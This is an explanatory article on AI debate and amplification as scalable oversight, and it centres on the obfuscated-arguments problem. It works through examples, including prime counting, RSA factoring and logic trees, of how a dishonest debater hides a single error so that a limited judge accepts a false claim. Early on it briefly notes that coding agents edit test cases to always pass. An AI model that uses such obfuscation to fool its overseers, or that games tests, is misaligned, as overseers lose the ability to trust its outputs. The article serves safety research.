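# The long-computation problem in AI debate and amplification: flaws that a limited check cannot find

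## Debate, amplification and what a limited judge can check

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work too large or too difficult for a person to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. Training a model to write contracts requires a verdict on each of a great many drafts, and no developer can pay experts to read them all in full.

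Debate and amplification are two proposals for reducing how much a person must read to check a large answer. Both break the answer into small parts and ask the person to check only a few of them. Both also suffer from the long computation problem, in which everyone involved can know that an argument is wrong but nobody can say where the mistake is. Checking a few parts will then usually miss the mistake, and the wrong answer stands. Researchers at OpenAI named the problem in 2020 and soon afterwards described it more generally as the obfuscated arguments problem.

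Poor supervision can do harm beyond the bad answer itself. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems doing software engineering in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. In some of these cases, the systems went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. The basic game runs as follows:

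1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers train each debater to raise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. Because human time is expensive, developers can also train a separate model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most of the games. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

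Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska, because the exchange stays on a single line of argument and a debater that switches to another line loses. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many other points the opponent has made.

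The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will keep facing an opponent that can expose the lie, and both debaters should learn in training that honesty is the better strategy. Irving and colleagues presented this as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. On its own, the judge was 59.4% accurate. In the debates, two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image, each declared a digit, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, and with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the dishonest debater did not have to name its digit in advance, accuracy with six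 pixels reached only 74.4%. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a weak judge does better when opponents choose the evidence. It is much weaker evidence about long arguments, because the game was only six moves long and the debaters chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 possible continuations with full access to the judge.

### Following one path down a tree

On this account, debates can be short because an argument has the shape of a tree. The claim in question is at the top, and each claim branches into the subclaims said to establish it, down to the leaves, which are claims simple enough for the judge to check. In a recursive debate, Alice sets out the subclaims, Bob disputes one of them, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone, so no one examines the rest of the tree.

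Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose, in a small version of this, that Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each level she must split the range in two and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to the count she gave for that range.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
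|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. The judge has tested one number and otherwise only done addition. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere in the range but could not have removed it, because if the counts for two halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If Alice had claimed six and given the correct count for every half, Bob would have lost when the dispute reached a single number, whichever halves he disputed.

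The tree with sixteen leaves had four levels, and each further level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree with twenty levels has 1,048,576. A judge can settle a dispute over a tree of that size by following about twenty disputed claims, each with the pair of subclaims that Alice offers for it, and testing a single number at the end.

A long computation fits into the same tree. Alice states the result after all the steps and the result after half of them, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. A computation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds.

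Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The question is written as a circuit, a network of AND and OR gates that turns the input into a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so a debater who says the gate outputs 0 must be able to point to an input that is 0. At an OR gate, the opponent, who says the output is 1, must be able to point to an input that is 1. The debaters take turns pointing until they reach one bit of the original input. The judge reads only the pointers and that bit, a total of 21 bits for a circuit twenty levels deep. The paper proves that, for every question debate can settle efficiently at all, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

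Whether a judge can trust a whole tree of arguments after checking one path depends on who chose the path. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate with human players at OpenAI, explained this in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). One debater has a tree in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a leaf with no flaw, the judge has grounds to trust the whole tree, but only if the searcher was playing well and would have gone to a flaw if there was one.

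Amplification, which Christiano and others also proposed in 2018, uses the same kind of tree but has no opponent. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, AI assistants answer them, the person combines the answers, and developers train a model to imitate the combined result. For the vacation question, Barnes suggested subquestions about the climates the traveller likes, the price of flights and the state of the passport. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they think the two could achieve roughly the same things in theory. In practice, the simplest form of amplification relies on the person, or a model trained to imitate the person, to think of the right subquestions, whereas debate gives an opponent an incentive to find the one that matters, even when there are far too many candidates for a person to list.

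### Completeness, soundness and the oracle

To prove anything about debate, theorists need a formal stand-in for the person, so they use a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes one small question and returns a yes or a no. Both the judge and the debaters can query it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, interpret a judge's query as asking a person and a debater's query as the model predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. The human effort a protocol requires is therefore the number of queries the judge makes.

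The oracle is a black box, so a protocol can use its verdicts but not any knowledge of how it reaches them. Well-known theorems in computer science show how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful, untrusted prover, but the main ones no longer hold when the computation includes calls to a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two provers compete, which is one reason for having a second debater.

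In the formal versions of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and a protocol should satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can win by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is wrong, Bob can win by playing honestly, whatever Alice does. Both conditions are needed because a judge who accepts every claim satisfies completeness, and one who rejects every claim satisfies soundness. When chance is involved, the definitions require the judge to accept a correct claim with probability above one half and a wrong claim with probability below one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

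### How far debate reaches in theory

Complexity classes group yes-or-no questions by the resources it takes to answer them or to check an answer. Theorists count an amount of time or memory as feasible if it is polynomial, that is, if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. An exponential amount multiplies with every few symbols added to the question and soon exceeds what any computer can supply. Five classes matter for debate, and each contains the one before it:

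- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be much harder than checking it.
- MA is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and has a limited chance of being wrong.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes up to a very large number is a problem of this kind, since a program can test the numbers one after another and store only the current number and the running count.
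- NEXP contains the questions for which every yes has a proof that may be exponentially long, so that even reading it takes exponential time.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of supervising an AI system, with a polynomial-time program in the place of the judge. A judge who answers questions unaided reaches P. A judge who checks an argument from one AI system reaches NP. With two debaters and one statement each, the question becomes whether Alice can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with Alice. Further turns extend the pattern. If H is the judge's verdict, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the statements, Alice has a winning strategy when

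∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which reads: there is a first statement such that for every reply there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. Computer scientists already knew that formulas of this kind, with a polynomial number of turns, capture exactly the questions in PSPACE. The main theorem of the 2018 paper follows almost at once: for any PSPACE question there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer. An extension from 2020, in which a debater can cross-examine its opponent, raises the limit to NEXP.

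Debate was attractive because of the gap between NP and PSPACE. A second debater and extra turns let the same judge decide questions whose full justification is exponentially large. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took it to mean that human supervision need not limit what a system can do.

### Debaters with limited computing power

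The theorem is about optimal play, which can require any amount of computation. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this in their conclusion, noting that their model has agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes an error. Every real AI system has limited computing power, which makes it a bounded debater.

Prime counting shows how strong the assumption is. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the tree has 200 levels, so the judge has to check only about 200 additions and run one primality test, which a computer can do easily. But the debaters must know how many primes there are in enormous ranges. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power of 100 steps for numbers of this size, which is more than 10³⁰.

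Without that computing power, both guarantees are in doubt. Completeness requires Alice to answer the subclaims correctly as well as the original question, so giving the correct total is not enough if she cannot also give the correct count for each half. Li and colleagues' completeness theorem explicitly assumes that Alice can solve the problem at every point of the tree that the debate might visit.

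In the 2018 scheme, soundness depends on Bob working out which of Alice's subclaims is false. Li and colleagues observe that this can take far more computation than it took Alice to write the subclaims down, and they call it a serious obstacle for bounded debaters. Bob may have strong reasons to think the total is wrong but be unable to tell which half is wrong. If he then disputes a half that Alice happens to have stated correctly, the debate moves into a part of the tree where there may be no mistake to find, and a judge who has checked every step correctly accepts a false claim.

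## How a flaw escapes a search that follows one path

A debater who knows that a claim is wrong, but not which part, has to guess where to look. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues named this the long computation problem in *Writeup* (2020). They had spent the second half of 2019 at OpenAI running debates between people, mostly over physics questions, and changing the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. They did not yet have a fix for the long computation problem and planned to work on it next.

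The problem arises when Alice defends a wrong answer by claiming that a very long computation, or a long and confusing argument, supports it. Bob knows the argument contains a mistake, but it is too long for him to work through, and Alice may not know where the mistake is either.

Barnes and colleagues described the outcome as a forced draw, since neither debater can show what is wrong with the other's case. Bob could do worse than a draw under their rules, because they treated an argument as correct if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it.

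In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post that introduced the broader name "obfuscated arguments", Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising, years earlier, the general worry that the best moves in a debate may take more computation than the debaters can do. The two texts from 2020 added small cases in which we can calculate how likely Bob is to miss the mistake.

### The odds of a blind search

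In the simplest kind of argument tree, every claim rests on two subclaims and is true only if both are true. A tree with d levels below the top claim has 2ᵈ leaves.

If exactly one leaf is false, then every claim on the path from that leaf to the top is also false, and every other claim in the tree is true. Bob has to stay on this path to reach the false leaf. At each level he sees two subclaims, one true and one false, and if he cannot tell them apart, he picks the false one half the time. If he picks a true subclaim even once, he cannot reach the false leaf, because everything below a true subclaim is also true. Over d levels, his probability of reaching the false leaf is therefore 1/2ᵈ.

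Repeating the debate improves Bob's chance of finding the false leaf, but slowly. The probability that he misses it in all n separate debates is (1 − 1/2ᵈ)ⁿ, so he needs about 3 × 2ᵈ debates for a 95% chance of finding it. If k leaves are false instead of one, his chance of finding one in a single debate rises only to about k/2ᵈ.

| Levels | Leaves | Chance of finding a single false leaf in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Chance in one debate with ten false leaves |
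|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 32 | 95 | about 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | about 1 in 100 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 | about 98,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million | about 1 in 105,000 |

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to spend at most ten minutes on a debate. At ten minutes each, 3,067 debates would take about 511 hours, and 3.1 million would take about sixty years without a break. Reading every leaf would be quicker in both cases, because repeated debates often end at leaves the judge has already checked.

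The effect on training is just as bad, because training gives Alice almost no incentive to be honest if she loses only one such debate in 1,024.

These figures assume that Bob has no idea which subclaim is false, and even partial knowledge changes them a great deal. If he picks the false subclaim 70% of the time at each level, his chance of finding the false leaf on a tree with twenty levels is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. If he is right 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 12%, and 24 debates are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on how well the debaters can tell where a mistake lies.

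### Two pipes, a missing string and a count

Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem in a debate about two pipes that squirt water, in which Barnes played both debaters. She believed that, without friction, the two pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use them to build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for the dishonest answer, that one pipe squirts farther, would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

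The dishonest side had an argument that involved neither. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster, as long as the fluid stays at the same height and loses no energy. The principle suggested that one of the pipes had the higher pressure, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther, so water from that pipe should go farther. Barnes, playing the honest debater, was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step failed.

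She did have the perpetual motion argument, which a judge might well have found simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on it, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other, and debate is meant to let the judge rule on one very small claim. They expected ruling on a small claim to work better in fields the judge does not understand.

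The pipe argument has only a few steps, so the odds in the table do not apply to it. Barnes could have disputed every step and still not found the error, because she did not understand the argument well enough. This is one person's experience with one question, but it suggests that even a short argument can be too confusing for both debaters.

In a more formal example, Alice and Bob debate whether any string of 0s and 1s satisfies a certain condition. Bob has an argument that such a string must exist, but the argument does not produce one. Alice says that none exists. She splits her claim into two cases, that no such string starts with 0 and that none starts with 1. She can split each case again on the next digit, and so on. If the strings have 100 digits and only one satisfies the condition, Alice's tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, only one of which is false.

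The string Bob lacks is what computer scientists call a witness, something that proves a claim once someone produces it. If he had it, he would win easily, because he could use its digits to choose which half to dispute at every level. He has to pick halves at random instead, so his chance of reaching the false leaf is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

Barnes and colleagues' third example is about counting, like the debate over primes. Both debaters can count exactly within a block of up to C numbers. For larger ranges they have a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is right on average but makes some errors. They also happen to know the exact total, y, for one large range made up of N blocks. Alice claims that the total is y + k, and she defends it as follows:

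1. She uses the heuristic to estimate the counts for the two halves of the range, a and b.
2. She works out the gap between the total she has claimed and the sum of her estimates, which is (y + k) − (a + b). On average the gap is k.
3. She adds half of the gap to each estimate and presents the results as exact counts. They add up to y + k, as the rules require.

Bob has the same heuristic. According to it, both counts are too high by the same amount, so it gives him no reason to prefer one half to the other. He picks one at random, and Alice repeats her three steps on that half.

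Suppose the total claimed for a range of 1,024 blocks is too high by 8, ignoring the heuristic's own errors for now. The half Bob picks is too high by 4, the next half by 2, and the next by 1. He can't go wrong in these three choices, because both halves are overcounted each time. He now has 128 blocks left. Counts are whole numbers, so in every later split one half's count is correct and the other's is too high by one. Bob has seven guesses left, and his chance of getting them all right is 1 in 128.

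Barnes and colleagues explain this by counting errors. Each time Bob chooses at random, he gives up on about half of the remaining errors, so he will probably end up with none if the tree has many more levels than log₂ of the number of errors. The tree here has 8 errors and ten levels, and log₂ of 8 is 3.

Alice has not removed the overcount. She could not remove it in the prime-counting debate either, but there Bob could tell which of her two counts was wrong. Her method also depends on a good heuristic. If its estimates are off by several for ranges only slightly larger than a block, many blocks will contain errors, and Bob will have a fair chance of finding one.

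### Factoring and formal logic

*Debate update* gives an example from cryptography in which the missing witness is a prime factor. Cryptographers published RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, as a challenge, and built it so that its prime factors would be extremely hard to find. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

Bob gives the honest answer, yes. He runs a primality test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. He then proves in two steps that the test is reliable. He shows first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

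Alice says no. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that the two claims look about equally likely.

Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, but the example assumes that he cannot factor the number. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice only needs to cover the numbers with up to 1,024 binary digits. If Bob chose halves at random, his chance of reaching the factor in any one debate would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

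Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own proof, saying that it contains a mistake somewhere but that she does not know where. For both proofs, one debater then vouches for every step and the other says that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, but so will almost every step in Alice's. To tell the two proofs apart by checking steps, the judge has to check enough of Bob's to be confident that it contains no error at all.

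Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might be able to convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than finding a factor. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof would then be good evidence for it, while his failure to find one in her argument would be very weak evidence for hers. They thought it should be possible to recognise arguments like Alice's and rule them out. A reader of the post also questioned the example, asking why the judge could not simply check every step of Bob's argument. Barnes and Christiano meant the example as a simple illustration, and thought that some of the arguments in their physics debates were much harder to tell from honest ones.

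They also showed how to build an argument with exactly one false leaf for any false claim at all. In the notation of formal logic, P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that Alice wants to defend. She picks some proposition A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both claims were true, F would follow. F is false, so (2) is true exactly when A is false, and one of the two claims must be wrong. Bob does not know whether A is true, so he does not know which claim to dispute. He can say that if A is true then A ⇒ F is false, but this only shows the judge that the two claims cannot both be true.

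Alice can defend each claim in the same way. She picks two more propositions, B and C, each with an even chance of being true. In support of (1) she claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

In support of (2) she claims:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair implies the claim above it, so Bob cannot object to the structure of the argument. The table shows whether each of the four leaves is true when F is false.

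| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Every row has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, each of the four leaves has a one in four chance of being the false one, so each is more likely to be true than false. Alice can keep splitting claims for as many levels as she likes, and there will still be exactly one false leaf, because a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false claim, and a true claim splits into two true ones. With twenty levels, any particular leaf has less than a one in a million chance of being false.

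Alice has far less work to do than Bob. The debate only expands the claims that Bob disputes, so Alice needs one new proposition at each level, or twenty in all, while Bob has to search among a million leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe a similar imbalance for obfuscated arguments in general. A dishonest debater can produce one in polynomial time, but an honest debater may need exponential time to refute it.

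The logic example has its own gap, however, because its leaves are longer than the claim at the top and no easier to check. Nobody in the example knows whether A and B are true, so nobody can tell whether (1.1) is false. The example shows how Alice can spread a single error over a large tree, but in a real debate she would also have to choose propositions that eventually lead to something the judge can check.

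### Depth, reading and computing power

A debate about a large argument can fail in three ways. The debate may run out of rounds, the judge may have too much to read, or the debaters may lack the computing power to find the mistake. Only the last produces the long computation problem, but the three are easy to confuse because in each case something is too long.

The number of rounds limits how deep a debate can go. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, the limit fell by one each time the debate moved to a new claim, and when it reached zero the judge had to rule on the claim the debaters had reached. If the tree of claims goes deeper than the limit, that claim may still be too complicated for the judge.

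Irving and colleagues had discussed this in 2018, suggesting that a debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance, as long as the debater can justify it. In their example, the question is who wins a board game, the debate has at most 100 moves, and the losing player can hold out for longer than that. Alice says that the game will go on too long to settle. She then plays it against Bob, who tries to win quickly while she tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved her wrong. Otherwise, she has shown that this debate is too short to settle the question.

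A long computation usually does not hit the depth limit. A tree with a million leaves has only twenty levels, so Bob reaches a leaf within the allowed number of rounds. He misses the flaw because he reaches the wrong leaf, and extra rounds would not help him.

The judge's reading limit causes a different problem, because it forces debaters to describe some things loosely, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. In the OpenAI debates, the text of a claim and the argument for it could have at most 250 characters in each round, which is too few to describe some things exactly.

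Barnes and colleagues give the example of an iceberg with air trapped inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together, and only the displacement of the ice alone increases. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when the opponent disputed the increase in displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent disputed the spill. The opponent could not reliably explain this switch to a judge within the character limit.

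Reading and computing power are separate limits, and a protocol can nearly remove one without changing the other. A 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes a debate in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. But the paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

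### Questioning a copy that has not seen the debate

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to their rules to deal with loose descriptions. After Alice makes a statement, Bob can ask a question about it to a copy of Alice from that moment. The copy has not seen anything that came later, so it does not know which part of her argument Bob plans to dispute. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. Bob may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes.

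In the iceberg debate, Bob would ask a copy of Alice whether she means the displacement of the ice and the air together or of the ice alone. If she says the ice alone, he disputes the claim that the water spills over. If she says both, he disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If her copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

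Cross-examination is easier to arrange with language models than with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, suggest running several copies of the model or removing the earlier messages of the debate from what the model sees. For people, Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had left the room comes back, reads the debate only up to the statement in question, and answers in the first debater's place. They had not yet tried this when they wrote about it.

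Their main theoretical example uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state (everything in its memory at a given moment) is too large for the judge to read. Alice makes a false claim about the final state, and the debaters search for the error by repeatedly halving the computation, as in any debate over a long computation.

Alice can describe the states only loosely. If she could describe them exactly, Bob would dispute the half that contains the error. The looseness matters little in the first round. Only one halfway state follows from the starting state, and only one leads to the final state that Alice claims. These two states must differ in at least one bit, so Bob can ask her for that bit and dispute the half that her answer makes false.

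After another round or two, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also loose descriptions. Exponentially many midpoints may then fit the first half, and exponentially many may fit the second, even though none fits both. Whichever half Bob disputes, Alice can pick a midpoint that makes that half correct. Bob cannot make her commit to a single midpoint with any feasible number of questions.

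With cross-examination, Bob puts his questions to copies of Alice from the very beginning of the debate. Suppose that for every moment of the computation she has a particular state in mind, so that when Bob asks one of these copies about any bit of that state, it gives the matching answer more than half the time. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Bob knows what the copies would answer, so he can play as if Alice had written out every state in full. At each level he disputes the half that contains an incorrect step.
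2. After n rounds they disagree about a single step. This step involves only a few bits, and the judge can read them.
3. If Alice states the bits that her copies would give, the judge can see that the step is wrong.
4. If she changes one of them, Bob asks the early copies about that bit. With ten questions, he has a better than 99.9% chance of getting at least one answer that contradicts her.

In effect, Alice has to commit to an exponentially long argument before the debate starts, although nobody ever writes it out. This is how cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. Theorists already knew that a checker could reach NEXP by questioning several provers that cannot communicate with each other.

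Cross-examination has a weakness even in theory, because it depends on Bob knowing how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does because the two debaters are copies of one model. A commenter on their text objected that identical debaters might each think about their own position and so end up knowing different things. A reply suggested letting the two debaters share internal computations as well as the same trained network.

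Barnes and colleagues also worried about training. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies, but the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates have to make the same move but cannot agree on it in secret. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable pair of strategies to settle on.

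### What a committed argument still hides

Even after Alice has committed to every step, Bob has to know which step is wrong. In the Turing machine example, he chooses the correct half because he knows the true state at the halfway point. Unless he has a shortcut, he has to run the machine for 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps to learn that state, which is more than 10²⁹ steps for n = 100. If the computation is short enough for both debaters to run, Bob can find the first wrong step without guessing.

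In the RSA debate, he cannot. Bob may ask as many copies of Alice as he likes whether there is a prime factor in any range he names, and they will all say no. Cross-examination can expose a debater who keeps changing her story, but these answers agree with one another and with everything Alice has said, so Bob has no contradiction to show the judge. Her answer is wrong only for ranges that contain the factor, and neither she nor Bob knows where the factor is.

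Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume, but they had hoped that a model might represent a huge argument compactly and use that to lead the judge to the right place. In December 2020 they concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have proofs short enough to check in full. On that view, cross-examination adds nothing to what debate between bounded debaters can establish.

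The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol that aims to avoid obfuscated arguments, does not let debaters answer each other with counterarguments, as earlier protocols did. The institute lists as an open problem whether a better protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without letting obfuscated arguments back in.

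## The same problem in amplification

Mistakes can also stay hidden in amplification, even though it has no debaters and so nobody with a reason to hide them, because the person at the top of the tree sees only the answers to a few subquestions and has to trust them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method in detail and reports tests on small problems. The method is meant for training models on tasks for which people cannot supply the right answers, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where the evidence on which was better takes ten years to arrive.

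### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. After reading X's answer, H asks another, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question. Developers record every subquestion and every final answer.
2. Developers use these records to train a second model, H′, to predict what H would ask and conclude.
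3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which saves human time.
4. Developers train X to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and so on. At every stage H and X together do a little better than X alone.

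One of the test problems used a permutation, a rule that sends each of the numbers from 1 to 64 to another place in the list. The task is to find where a number ends up after, say, eight applications of the rule. H asks X where the number goes after four applications, then asks where that result goes after four more. X has learned to answer questions about four applications from pairs of questions about two. For a single application, H can look up the answer.

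X learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H, depending on the task. But H was a hand-written program that always split the question in a suitable way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

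### The tree behind the loop

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the loop more compactly. Amp(M) is a person answering a question with access to a model M, and developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). After the first round, M imitates a person working alone. After the second, it imitates a person who can consult the first-round model, and each further round adds a level to the tree.

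If the imitation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, M would give the same answers as an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In Filan's interview, Barnes described HCH as a person who can ask subquestions of copies of themselves, who can in turn ask more copies, and so on. If each person asks three subquestions, a tree twelve levels deep has more than half a million leaves.

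Nobody ever runs this whole tree, because each training step splits a question only once. The finished model answers directly, often by a method quite unlike the splits that H used, so an inspector has no complete argument to read. An inspector who doubts an answer has to build the tree by asking for the subquestions, then for the subquestions of those, and so on.

The tree is also awkward to test with people. As Barnes pointed out, a tree with thirty questions needs thirty participants, because no participant is allowed to know the whole context. A debate about the same tree needs only two debaters and a judge.

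### Questions that no copy can answer

A reader of the December 2020 post on obfuscated arguments asked how the problem would affect amplification. Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition of the question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. She added that the resulting tree of subquestions gives the wrong answer, and that people cannot always distinguish it from a good tree with the right answer without expanding the whole tree. Barnes planned a longer post on this, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

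The factoring example shows how such a tree could arise without any dishonesty. Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 has a smaller prime factor, and splits the question into smaller and smaller ranges, as Alice did. A range small enough to check directly almost never contains a factor, so X learns to answer "no" and is nearly always right. X would learn otherwise only if training happened to draw the range containing the factor, which is as unlikely as Bob guessing that range. H combines two "no" answers into another "no", and X learns to imitate H, so the wrong answer passes up the tree to the original question.

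HCH would get this right, because one of its many people would check the range that contains the factor. The trained model cannot reproduce a tree of that size, so it gives the usual answer for every range.

H could instead split the question as Bob did, using a primality test, and reach the correct answer, yes. H could not determine which of the two trees to trust by checking a few subanswers.

Nothing in the loop corrects X in a case like this. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to the training of Go and chess programs, which also learn to imitate a stronger version of themselves that searches ahead. But those programs also get the result of each game, while amplification judges X only against the answers that H and X reach together. The 2018 experiments made the problems harder once X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data, but H′ and X had produced those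 answers, so a mistake they shared would not have lowered the score. Christiano and colleagues could also test X against the correct answers, because a program could solve their problems, but no one could run such a test for the transit system until years later.

### Independent slips and how to repair them

A model can also make mistakes on questions it usually gets right. In the permutation task, these small errors built up with depth. At each level, H′ and X together were slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because they needed several correct answers from X at once. X was in turn less accurate than the combination it was imitating.

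Suppose a conclusion holds only if every leaf is right, and each copy of X has an independent 0.1% chance of getting its leaf wrong. With 1,000 leaves, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 leaves it is about 0.005%.

Repetition fixes this with little extra computation. If three copies answer each leaf question and the majority decides, the majority answer is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million.

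| Leaves | One copy per leaf | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 5.0% | 99.0% |

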